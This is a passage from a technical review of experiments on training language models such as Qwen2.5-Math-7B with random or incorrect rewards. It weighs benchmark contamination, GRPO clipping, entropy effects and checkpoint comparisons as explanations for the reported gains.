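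Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the experiment and found an even stronger baseline by testing the original model without its chat template, the markers that present a problem as a turn in a conversation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, not trained on such conversations, and the template lowered its accuracy sharply. Without the template, and always choosing the most probable next token, the original model roughly matched the accuracy that spurious training achieved on MATH-500, so almost none of the gain remains by this comparison.

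The dispute over the starting score doesn't affect comparisons between trained models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B finished 7.7 points lower with random rewards than with correct ones, and 5.0 points lower with incorrect labels. So although its score rose during training, random and incorrect rewards harmed the model relative to correct ones.

### Had the model seen the problems before?

A low baseline doesn't explain why only some models were so easy to improve. Wu and colleagues considered two explanations, that Qwen might be better at mathematics or that its pretraining data might have included the benchmark problems.

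To look for such contamination, they showed each model only the beginning of a problem and let it continue. One MATH-500 problem asks for how many positive integers n > 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different problem about divisors.

Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model completed any problems from the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which are newer. Mathematical skill can't easily explain this contrast, since it doesn't let a model guess the exact wording of the rest of a question. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of the MATH-500 problems, so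 models of equal size can differ greatly in how much of a benchmark they have memorized.

Wu and colleagues then trained on problems the models couldn't have seen. They generated arithmetic expressions at random from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. For expressions with five operations, and again for expressions with ten, they used 700 problems for training and 300 for testing. Since the answers often have many decimal places, the correct reward gave partial credit. For a model's answer a and a true answer b, it was

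$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+10^{-6}},\,1\right)$$

An answer of 8,600 to a problem whose true answer is 8,586 therefore earns almost 0.5, because its relative error is tiny.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually scored higher than the best of 16 answers from the original model. Two runs with random rewards were unstable and produced no reliable improvement. Incorrect labels gave at most small, unsteady gains, which faded as the expressions grew from five operations to ten. Inverted rewards, which give 1 to wrong answers and 0 to right ones, quickly destroyed the model's performance, as the theory predicts for J = −1. Spurious rewards lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's performance below its starting level.

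Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical ability, caused the gains on MATH-500. The experiment does show that spurious rewards don't improve Qwen's mathematics in general. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the gains, because long arithmetic differs from competition problems in ways other than being new to the model. For instance, switching to code may help a model translate a word problem into a calculation, a step that arithmetic expressions don't require.

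Wu and colleagues' comparison of answers before and after training has a similar weakness. With random rewards, the overlap in wording was 0.60 on MATH-500 (where 1 means identical) and about 0.25 on the new arithmetic problems. They interpret the high overlap as a sign of retrieval from memory. But once a single digit differs between two arithmetic solutions, every later line differs too, so some of the contrast would appear even without memorisation.

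Some of Shao and colleagues' examples also don't fit the idea that the model simply recalls answers. When they changed the numbers in a MATH-500 problem about converting 999 to base six, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote similar code and solved the new versions, though it had got the original wrong. When they retold the problem as a story about counting objects, the model stopped using code. Lambert suspects that Qwen's developers trained it on near-copies of benchmark problems with different numbers. If so, contamination and code reasoning are compatible explanations, because the model would have learned from the near-copies to answer such questions in code.

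*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) argues that spurious rewards can help even without contamination and offers a model to explain how.

### Tracing the gains inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorised answers in the internal computations of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They compared the original model with versions that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards.

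They first measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to a text. During training on incorrect labels, perplexity fell on the correct MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text, including the question, so the model was getting better at predicting the answers and worse at predicting the text around them. Both measures rose in Llama and OLMo. Perplexity on LiveMathBench stayed high throughout.

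Yan and colleagues used a technique called path patching to find where the change took effect. They copied the internal activity of one layer at a time from the trained model into the original and measured how much of the accuracy gain this recovered. Copying the feed-forward parts of a layer, which other research links to stored facts, recovered more than copying the attention parts, which move information between positions in the text. The recovery stayed high up to layer 20 and dropped suddenly at layer 21, a pattern that did not appear in Llama.

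Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a memorised answer and that later layers adapt to it. They also report that strengthening or weakening particular feed-forward units in these layers raises or lowers accuracy on contaminated benchmarks. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the units affect the score. The exact location is less certain because recovery was also high in earlier layers, so the patching results show where the effect ends more clearly than where it begins.

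A bigger difficulty is that they counted a problem as memorised if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A problem that the model newly solved by switching to code would also meet that definition. The internal changes they found may therefore reflect a mixture of recalled answers and better ways of solving problems. Their partial-prompt test offers some separate support for memorisation. After training, the model could more easily complete the newly solved problems from a fragment on MATH-500, but not on LiveMathBench.

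### Which gains remain

If recall of the benchmark drives the gains, they should be largest on the benchmarks that the model can recite. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B they mostly are. The table sets Wu and colleagues' completion rates beside the gains from spurious rewards that Shao and colleagues, and Yan and colleagues, observed:

| Benchmark | Problems completed word for word from the first 60% | Effect of spurious rewards |
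| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | +13.8 to +24.1 points |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | about +10 points |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | −0.4 to +4.5 points |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | marginal gain |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | among the largest changes |

MinervaMath, a set of 272 quantitative problems, is the exception. Yan and colleagues chose to study it as a contaminated benchmark because accuracy on it changed so much, yet the model could complete the wording of only one problem. Either the model memorized the answers without the wording, or spurious training produced a large gain in some other way, such as by improving formatting.

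The AIME 2025 result is probably the fairest test, because its competition problems came out after the models did. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, so the problems weren't too hard for training to help. The range for the other rewards includes majority vote, which isn't spurious. Because the test has only 30 problems, Shao and colleagues warn that differences below about two points may mean nothing. On LiveMathBench, Yan and colleagues found that correct, incorrect and random rewards improved performance on the same questions, and they attribute that gain to formatting.

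Spurious rewards still modestly improve how Qwen2.5-Math-7B presents and approaches its answers, but a good prompt provides much of the same improvement. The gain from correct rewards is more robust, since it is larger than the gain from any prompt that Shao and colleagues tried and extends to new problems. Shao and colleagues have moved toward this view, and the ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* says that gains from random rewards do not reflect genuine improvements in capability. Llama and OLMo2 gained little from spurious rewards.

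Researchers have checked the smaller Qwen models much less thoroughly. The Python sentence alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.2% to 60.4%, so its starting score was probably even further below what it could do than the 7B model's. The 1.5B model's slower response to random rewards is therefore poor evidence that larger models withstand wrong rewards better. The smaller model may only have been slower to adopt a style that one sentence could have produced. Contamination could also distort comparisons between model sizes. If larger models remember more of a benchmark, as Shao and colleagues' conjecture about pretraining knowledge would suggest, they could recover more of their score under a useless reward and look more robust than they would on new problems.

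## Clipping, entropy and other effects of the training algorithm

A coin flip carries no information about which answers are right, so a systematic gain in accuracy must come from something else in the training procedure. Under GRPO, every answer has an expected advantage of zero, whatever it contains. This holds even for a fairly accurate model, where most of the rewarded answers are right, because GRPO also pushes down the unrewarded answers, and Shao and colleagues point out that most of those are right as well. If 12 of 16 answers are right, the coin rewards six of the 12 on average, and the upward and downward pushes on right answers cancel.

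Accuracy can still change under random rewards in two ways. The algorithm may apply the advantages unevenly, which would tend to move accuracy in the same direction in every run. Chance may also raise or lower accuracy substantially in individual runs. The dispute over random rewards is largely about which of these effects produced the gains.

### How clipping could favour likely tokens

Shao and colleagues suspect clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one batch of rollouts can move a token's probability. Clipping can act only after the model has changed from the version that generated the rollouts. In their runs, each training step collects 1,024 rollouts and makes eight updates on 128 rollouts each. At the first update, the model has not yet changed, so every token's ratio of new to old probability is 1. By the eighth, some tokens' probabilities have moved more than 20% from their old values,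 past the limit set by the clip ratio ε = 0.2.

When a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, clipping cancels the update if the token's answer was rewarded, because that update would raise the probability further. If the answer was not rewarded, the update goes ahead. When a fair coin toss determines each reward and answers are in groups of 16, positive advantages add 0.48 to the average and negative ones subtract 0.48, so removing the positive ones leaves a net push downwards. For the same reason, a token whose probability has fallen by more than 20% gets a net push upwards. Between these limits, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average.

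So far this only pulls tokens back towards where they started. The preference for likely tokens comes from the limits, which are proportional to a token's old probability. Shao and colleagues give an example with two tokens:

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old probability | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Lower limit (× 0.8) | 0.68 | 0.016 |
| Upper limit (× 1.2) | 1.02 | 0.024 |
| Push from clipping above the upper limit | never occurs | downwards |
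| Push from clipping below the lower limit | upwards | upwards |

Because no probability can exceed 1, clipping can push the likely token up but never down. It pushes the unlikely token down after a gain of only 0.4 percentage points. Over many updates, this should concentrate probability on what the model already tended to write. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes Python code, which helps it solve problems. Llama has no such useful tendency to strengthen, which would explain why the same random rewards don't help it.

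Interconnects quotes a similar argument from the developers of DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They observed that clipping lets likely tokens gain probability easily but restricts how much unlikely ones can gain, which limits exploration, so they proposed a higher upper clipping limit.

The example with two tokens doesn't quite establish the direction of the effect, because clipping also pushes the unlikely token up if its probability falls below 0.016. The net effect depends on which limit tokens cross more often. The unlikely token reaches its upper limit when its logit, the score from which the model computes its probability, rises by 0.19, and its lower limit when its logit falls by 0.23. Random logit changes that are equally large in both directions would therefore cross the upper limit somewhat more often. The net push on the unlikely token would be downwards, which is consistent with the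 account, but the margin is small. The likely token's logit would have to fall by 0.98 before clipping affected it, so most of the effect must come from unlikely tokens.

### Switching clipping off

To test this account, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with coin-flip rewards and no clipping. In some runs they deleted the clipping term from the code. In others they kept the term but made only one update per batch of rollouts, so clipping never took effect. They did this either by using all the rollouts in one large update or by collecting fewer rollouts at a time.

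With clipping, the average probability of the tokens in the model's answers rose, the model wrote more code, and accuracy increased. Without clipping, this average stayed roughly constant, and none of the runs in the main comparison reproduced the accuracy gain within 650 steps.

This result became less clear with more random seeds. The runs with one update per batch stayed within a stable range, but those with the clipping term deleted varied wildly, and some reached high accuracy, so a model can improve with coin-flip rewards even without clipping. The stable runs are also weaker evidence for the clipping explanation than they seem, because they made only an eighth as many updates, which alone might have kept accuracy flat.

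In 2025 Shao and colleagues called the clipping account a conjecture and left room for other causes. They presented it as the explanation in their February 2026 revision and in their plain-language summary for ICML 2026. The runs without clipping justify more caution.

### Algorithms without clipping

If clipping causes the gains, algorithms that don't clip should not produce them. In *Heuristics Considered Harmful* (2025), Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four algorithms by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH problems with random rewards.

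RLoo, the simplest of the four, compares each reward with the average of the others in its group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Two of the four algorithms were GRPO and PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipping. The third neither divides by the standard deviation nor clips. The fourth, REBEL, adjusts the model so that the change in the relative probability of two answers matches the difference between their rewards. The last two follow the true gradient of the expected reward, or one closely related to it, and under random rewards the true gradient is zero.

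RLOO and REBEL left accuracy flat under random rewards and raised it under correct rewards. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably under random rewards, but not in a consistent direction. GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another.

Oertell and colleagues then ran a test without language, using a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two arms that pay equally well on average. The basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, developed no preference between the arms, while GRPO drifted towards whichever arm it was more likely to choose at the start. This drift supports the central idea of the clipping account, and neither Python nor memorised benchmark problems can explain it.

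The comparison doesn't isolate clipping, because RLoo also lacks GRPO's division by the standard deviation. But coin-flip rewards don't depend on the answer, so the expected advantage is zero with or without this division. Clipping is therefore the more likely source of the bias in the bandit problem. This doesn't show that the same bias raises accuracy in a language model. If it were strong enough to determine the outcome there, it should have moved both GRPO runs in the same direction.

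The flat RLOO results also fit Shao and colleagues' runs with one update per batch, which were stable. Their results varied wildly when each batch of rollouts was used for eight updates with no limit on the ratios. Reusing rollouts in this way may cause the instability, but so could the larger number of updates.

### The case against clipping

Chen and colleagues repeated Shao and colleagues' random-reward experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used the same training problems, group size, learning rate and clip ratio, but a different prompt. In their runs, accuracy on MATH-500 often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it.

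They also tried stricter clip ratios of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs each. Some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones reached about 70% regardless of the ratio. If clipping supplied the learning signal, tightening it should have changed the gain, but it mainly made the successful runs more alike. With groups of eight rollouts instead of 16, most runs improved but training was less stable.

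Chen and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that clipping is too weak to matter. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens in this model, or roughly four in an answer of 4,096, and never more than 0.2%. They split GRPO's objective into the part that would exist without clipping and the correction that clipping adds, and prove that, with their training settings, the average size of the first part is at least 17 times that of the correction.

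This bound compares sizes but not directions. When rewards are coin flips, the larger part is positive as often as negative, so it averages out, whereas a small correction can accumulate if its direction stays the same. A push that always had the same direction would overtake a randomly signed push 17 times its size after about 290 updates. Shao and colleagues' runs made 2,400 updates. The real correction won't be so consistent, and it may be much smaller than the bound allows, so this calculation shows only that the factor of 17 can't refute the clipping account, not that the account is correct.

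The training runs are better evidence, and they show that clipping is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gain. The unclipped runs in Shao and colleagues' appendix also indicate that it isn't necessary. Clipping could still raise the average result across many seeds. Six runs per setting are too few to rule that out, since their outcomes ranged from a large gain to a loss.

The results of Oertell and colleagues don't settle the dispute either, because their set-up was different. Chen and colleagues note that Oertell's team limited answers to 1,024 tokens, used a fifth of the learning rate and half the batch size, and trained on a different set of problems. The lower learning rate alone could produce flatter curves, because it makes each update smaller.

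### Clipping and entropy

Clipping does have one effect that Chen and colleagues confirm. It lowers the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible answers:

$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log p(y)$$

A model that gives two answers equally often has an entropy of 0.69, and one that gives them 90% and 10% of the time has an entropy of 0.33. In the random-reward runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

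The rise is surprising, because the standard formula predicts no change at all under random rewards. That formula relates the change in entropy to whether likely answers earn higher advantages than unlikely ones, and coin flips make the two unrelated. But it keeps only the largest term of the calculation. Chen and colleagues work out the next one, treating a whole answer as a single choice. For a model that chooses between two answers with probabilities β and 1 − β, the sign of the expected change is opposite to the sign of

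$$\Phi = 1 + (1-2\beta)\,\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

At β = 0.5, Φ is 1, so random updates lower entropy on average. At β = 0.9, Φ is about −0.76, so they raise entropy on average. The sign changes at β = 0.824, and at 0.176 for the less likely answer. A model that is already very sure of its answer has much more room to become less sure than to become surer, so random changes tend to make it less certain.

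To see which case applies to the real model, Chen and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of 500 training problems. The estimated Φ was negative for 358 of the problems, which fits the rise in entropy without clipping. Their formula for clipped training contains an extra term that lowers entropy. With the values from their experiments, this term outweighs the others, so the formula predicts the fall in entropy they observed.

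This supports half of the clipping account, since clipping evidently concentrates probability on what the model already prefers. It also weakens the argument from the factor of 17, because a correction that touches only one token in a thousand had a systematic effect, reversing the direction in which entropy moved.

Lowering entropy by concentrating probability on a model's most common answer raises accuracy on problems where that answer is right and reduces it on the others. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time. If training moves all the probability to the more common answer, accuracy on that problem rises to 100%. If the model instead starts with the right answer 40% of the time and the wrong one 60% of the time, the same change reduces accuracy to zero.

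Chen and colleagues found evidence of this when they replaced the training problems with harder ones from past AIME competitions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy then fluctuated without much improvement over 20 passes through the problems, and in one run entropy and accuracy fell together. Without clipping, entropy rose on the same problems, and again some runs improved while others got worse. Entropy alone therefore can't predict whether a run will succeed.

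Clipping also prevents oversized updates, which was its original purpose. Chen and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on answers from R1, without clipping. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 the updates became enormous and accuracy collapsed. They chose Qwen2.5-Math-7B for their main experiments partly because its moderate size and short answers make such collapses less likely. If larger models that write longer answers need clipping to stay stable, a comparison of model sizes without clipping may measure their stability more than their response to random rewards.

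### Do stronger models suffer less damage?

Chen and colleagues propose that coin flips help strong models more than weak ones because they do them less damage. Their argument starts with the push that a group of answers gives to the right ones. To calculate it, they subtract the group's mean reward from the reward of each right answer and add up the results. If $n_c$ of the G answers are right, a perfect checker gives a push of $n_c(1 - n_c/G)$. They define damage as the difference between this ideal push and the actual one. Under fair coin flips, the expected damage is

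$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

and its variance is a quarter of that. The table applies these formulas to groups of 16:

| Right answers among the 16 | Push with a perfect checker | Expected damage from coin flips | Average push that remains | Standard deviation of the push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
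| 12 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.48 |

Expected damage decreases as the number of right answers grows only once more than half the answers are right, though Chen and colleagues leave out this condition. The formula is symmetric, so the expected damage is the same for a model with one right answer in 16 as for a model with 15.

The damage is also small at both ends of the accuracy range, but only because even a perfect checker gives a weak push when one or 15 answers are right. At every accuracy, coin-flip rewards reduce the ideal push to zero on average. This matches the J = 0 result in the theory of random checker errors, and it doesn't explain why any model, strong or weak, would improve.

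The variance formula was meant to explain why training curves looked smoother for models near 70% accuracy than for models near 50%, but it predicts a standard deviation only about 8% smaller at 70%. It also predicts smooth curves for very weak models. Something else probably accounts for most of the visible difference, such as stronger models having fewer problems left on which their answers could change.

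Another theorem divides the damage between groups with more false positives than false negatives and groups with the reverse. In a group with 12 right answers out of 16, false negatives outnumber false positives 96% of the time, and the reverse happens only 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues infer that strong models are more likely to improve because less of their damage comes from rewarding wrong answers. But false negatives are more common here because there are more right answers that can go unrewarded by chance. Chen and colleagues also prove that the expected damage is the same in both kinds of group, so the average push on right answers is zero in both.

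The damage model therefore doesn't explain why strong models would gain from coin-flip rewards. The entropy results suggest that they gain because training concentrates probability on their most common answer, which is more often right than a weak model's. The benefit would then depend on base accuracy even though the reward carries no information. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because some models improved while their entropy rose.

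### Comparing four models

Larger models might still benefit more, whatever the mechanism. Chen and colleagues trained four models of 1.5B to 32B parameters with coin-flip rewards. The smallest, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, did not improve as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved about as much as the 7B model, even though ordinary Llama models tend to get worse under random rewards. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the developers of Qwen, improved steadily early in training on the hard AIME problems.

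This looks like a pattern in which larger models gain more. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the models' strength, not their size, and the models differ in much else besides:

| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | QwQ-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Family | Qwen | Qwen | Llama | Qwen |
| Fine-tuned on R1's answers | no | no | yes | no |
| Longest answer allowed, in tokens | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
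| Training problems | DeepScaleR | DeepScaleR and AIME | DeepScaleR and AIME | AIME only |
| Included in the average over six runs | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Clipping in those six runs | on | off | on | – |

The closest thing to a comparison of size is between the two Qwen2.5-Math models, but the summary of the results compares clipped runs of the 1.5B model with unclipped runs of the 7B model. This favours the larger model, since Chen and colleagues report that the 7B model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. They also ran the 7B model with clipping, and using those runs would make the comparison fairer, although the two models would still differ in base accuracy.

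R1-Distill-Llama-8B has only about a billion more parameters than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so comparing them provides almost no evidence about size. The result mainly shows that ordinary Llama models' poor response to coin-flip rewards isn't a fixed property of the family. R1-Distill-Llama-8B may respond differently because of its fine-tuning on R1's answers, the higher starting accuracy this produced, or its longer answers.

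Chen and colleagues also take the distilled Llama model's improvement as evidence that contamination doesn't explain the gains, but they say that both its base model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500, the benchmark they used to measure that improvement. QwQ-32B is the only one of the four models well above 8B parameters, and it has no smaller counterpart trained in the same way. Stronger models don't always gain either. Shao and colleagues found that models already trained with reinforcement learning improved very little under nearly all their rewards, including informative ones.

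Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved on the easier DeepScaleR problems but not reliably on the AIME problems. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is nearly the same size but more accurate, did improve on the AIME problems. These results suggest that a model's starting accuracy on the training problems matters more than its size, at least for random rewards.

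## What the starting model contributes at a fixed size

Qwen2.5-Math-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B differ in family, fine-tuning and starting accuracy, so comparing them can't show which of these matters. Checkpoints of a single model, the copies that developers save during its training, allow a cleaner comparison because they share the same architecture and number of parameters. Size therefore can't explain any difference between them.

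In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. Of these, 25 come from pretraining on 3,896 billion tokens of mostly web text. The other 12 come from mid-training, a later stage with 50 billion tokens of more selective, task-focused data.

Each run lasted 500 steps, with one problem and four rollouts per step. The problems were arithmetic word problems that the team generated from templates, using 800 for training and 200 for testing. Each checkpoint had four runs with correct rewards and eight with coin flips. Three of the checkpoints illustrate the pattern:

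| Checkpoint | Starting accuracy | Mean gain from correct rewards, in points | Mean gain from coin flips, in points | Final accuracy with coin flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early pretraining (34B tokens) | 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.5 | 0% to 2.0% |
| End of pretraining (3,896B tokens) | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 | 2.0% to 13.0% |
| Early mid-training (5B tokens more) | 13.5% | +85.9 | +26.8 | 2.5% to 77.5% |

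Mao and colleagues call these stages dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught). The last 5 billion tokens added about 0.13% to the model's training, but the mean gain from coin-flip rewards rose from 4.3 to 26.8 points. That gain came from four of the eight runs, which finished between 59.0% and 77.5%. The other four finished at 17.5% or below.

The model can't have memorised the answers, because the test problems were new, but it had trained on similar word problems during mid-training. When correct rewards start to help also depends on the task. At 462 billion tokens, they raised accuracy from 3% to about 97% on questions about invented people and cities, while the best arithmetic run reached only 8.5%. On Python programming, correct rewards did little until mid-training.

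Checkpoints with equal accuracy can respond differently even to correct rewards. The checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens both started at 3.5% on arithmetic, and correct rewards took them to averages of 5.3% and 31.1%. (The paper's abstract compares the later checkpoint's best run, 55%, with the earlier one's best, 8.5%.)

### Best runs and average runs

The paper's main graphs of results across checkpoints show the best run's final accuracy, with individual runs as faint points. The averages are much less impressive. Over the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the mean gain from coin flips ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. It exceeded ten points at three checkpoints and was negative at four. The average over all 12 was 3.7 points, slightly less than the gain at the end of pretraining. Mid-training made very good outcomes possible, but coin flips didn't reliably improve the model.

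The contrast is greater on the questions about invented people. One checkpoint started at 55% and its best coin-flip run reached 81%, but the other seven runs lost accuracy and the average fell to 18%. Average accuracy fell by 7 to 37 points at all four mid-training checkpoints tested on this task.

Many gains also disappeared during training. On arithmetic, 35 of the 96 mid-training runs with coin-flip rewards reached 50% at some evaluation, but only 15 finished at or above that level. In a smaller experiment, Mao and colleagues gave five runs correct rewards for 50 steps and coin-flip rewards for the remaining 450. One run reached 90.5% at step 100 but finished at 3.0%, and another fell from 78.5% to 1.0%. The other three kept large gains.

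Starting accuracy doesn't predict which checkpoints benefit. The three of the 12 checkpoints with mean gains above ten points were the two with the lowest starting accuracy (11.5% and 13.5%) and the one with the highest (26.0%).

All of these results depend on how responses are scored. The main scorer accepts a number in several places and, if it finds none there, takes the last number in the response. Under a stricter scorer that accepts only the requested answer line, all 15 successful runs score below 50%, and 14 score 4.5% or less. The models' answers may well be right, but they evidently didn't learn the requested format from coin-flip rewards.

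The starting scores are even less reliable. The checkpoint from the end of pretraining often answered a question and then invented another one, so the scorer could take a number from the wrong question. Ignoring everything after the invented question raises the checkpoint's starting accuracy from 2.5% to 41.5%. As much as half of its 79.5-point gain from correct rewards may therefore come from learning to stop after answering, although the team didn't rescore those runs. The same problem came up in the dispute over Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score.

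### The same answers and the same coin flips

Chen and colleagues' damage model relies on the mix of right and wrong answers that a language model produces. To test whether this mix is enough to explain why models respond differently to training, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints on exactly the same answers.

They used the checkpoint from the end of pretraining and the one from early mid-training. Each wrote four answers to each of 500 problems. Both checkpoints then trained on both sets of answers, with the same coin flips and the same initial values for the small set of added weights that training adjusts. There were 16 runs of each combination:

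| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Mean gain, in points | Mean change in either direction, in points | Best final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | +0.6 | 1.8 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | +4.5 | 13.6 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | +2.9 | 3.6 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | +13.7 | 14.3 | 57.0% |

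Whichever checkpoint wrote the answers, both learners trained on the same rewarded wrong answers and the same unrewarded right ones. The mix of answers can't explain why the mid-training checkpoint changed more, and neither can clipping, which these runs didn't use. The test shows that something else about the learner matters, but it doesn't refute Chen and colleagues' theory in its own setting, where each model learns from its own answers.

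The experiment gives stronger evidence that the two checkpoints differ in how much they change than in how much they improve. Only one of the six planned statistical tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that the mid-training checkpoint changed more, in either direction, when both checkpoints learned from the pretraining checkpoint's answers. With those answers, the mid-training checkpoint had the larger gain in only six of the 16 pairs, and its higher mean was due to a few very successful runs.

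When scoring ignores invented questions, the effect of coin-flip rewards still depends on the starting model, but the model that starts out more accurate is now the one that gets worse. The pretraining checkpoint starts at 41.5% and loses 13 to 20 points on average, while the mid-training checkpoint starts at 14.5% and gains about 24.

### Prompts without a problem

Mao and colleagues also changed the training prompts while keeping the starting model fixed. They used the last mid-training checkpoint, which scored 20.5% before reinforcement learning, and always tested it on real arithmetic problems. In one condition, random tokens replaced the problem, but the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and the labels "Question:" and "Answer:". In another, the whole prompt was random tokens.

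| Training prompt | Runs | Mean final accuracy | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that ended at 5% or less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real arithmetic problems | 32 | 14.0% | 3 | 15 |
| The same problems with shuffled words | 16 | 15.6% | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated questions with the maths instruction | 16 | 23.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the maths instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 0 | 0 |

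Accuracy could improve without real maths problems, and the best run with the instruction and random tokens reached 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% at every evaluation, even though training changed the added weights by a similar amount.

The team interprets the instruction as a cue that lets the model draw on what it knows about maths. A simpler explanation is that the test prompts contain the same instruction and labels, so training with them affects the test answers more, for better or worse. The statistics fit this explanation at least as well. Scores moved up or down by more than ten points in half of the 32 runs with the instruction and in none of the runs without it. Counting only gains, the difference is four runs against none, which could be chance. The prompts made only of random tokens also left out digits and words such as "answer", so the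 instruction wasn't the only difference.

The real-problem runs also show that a small experiment can easily miss a gain. None of the first eight runs gained more than ten points, but three of the next 24 did, finishing at 38.0%, 75.5% and 78.0%.

Two other models of similar size moved in opposite directions when trained on random tokens with the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 44.3% to an average of 50.8%, with one run reaching 91.5%. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 25.5% to an average of 16.6%, although one of its eight runs reached 64%.

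### What the gains measure

Mao and colleagues propose using coin-flip training to measure what a model could learn to do. They call this reachability, the highest expected accuracy that any allowed training procedure can achieve from a given starting model within a fixed budget:

$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta_0)=\sup_{\mathcal{A}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Acc}(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0))\right]$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $\mathcal{A}$ is an allowed procedure and B is the budget. A procedure is allowed here only if it never uses the answer key, so that training can't teach the model the answers that training is supposed to reveal.

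Coin-flip rewards cannot give a model any information about which answers are correct. If two training runs have the same starting model, problems and random draws but different answer keys, both begin by sampling the same answers. The coin flips do not depend on the keys, so both runs also receive the same rewards and make the same update. The same is true of each later step, so the runs end with identical models.

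Picking the best of eight runs after training uses the answer key and can convey up to three bits of information, enough to choose a run at 80% over one at zero. The definition of reachability also refers to expected accuracy, so the mean of the runs can estimate a lower limit on reachability, but the best run can't. At the checkpoint whose mean gain was −11.8 points, that lower limit is below the model's starting accuracy, so it doesn't show what the model could learn.

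The paper also claims to prove that correct rewards gain at least as much as random ones. The proof compares coin-flip rewards only with other procedures that ignore the answer key, so it doesn't cover correct rewards. The averages for nearly all the tested checkpoints fit the claim, but this is an observation rather than a proof.

The proof also leaves open how accuracy can change when the average push is zero. Updates in random directions can still have a systematic effect if behaviour responds unevenly to them. For a smooth measure of behaviour f and a learning rate η, the team derives an expected change of approximately

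$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\nabla^2 f\; C\right)$$

where C describes the size and direction of the random variation in the updates, and $\nabla^2 f$ describes how f curves around the current model. Both depend on the starting model, and C also depends on the prompts. The result can be positive or negative, so the formula explains why models respond differently without predicting which will improve.

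The evidence is mixed on whether smaller groups of rollouts have larger effects. The formula might imply that they do, because their updates vary more. In one set of experiments, five of 15 runs with groups of four gained more than ten points, compared with none of 15 with groups of eight. An earlier sweep of 1,224 runs found almost no difference, with success rates of 11.4% and 10.9%.

### A newer 7B model and a smaller one

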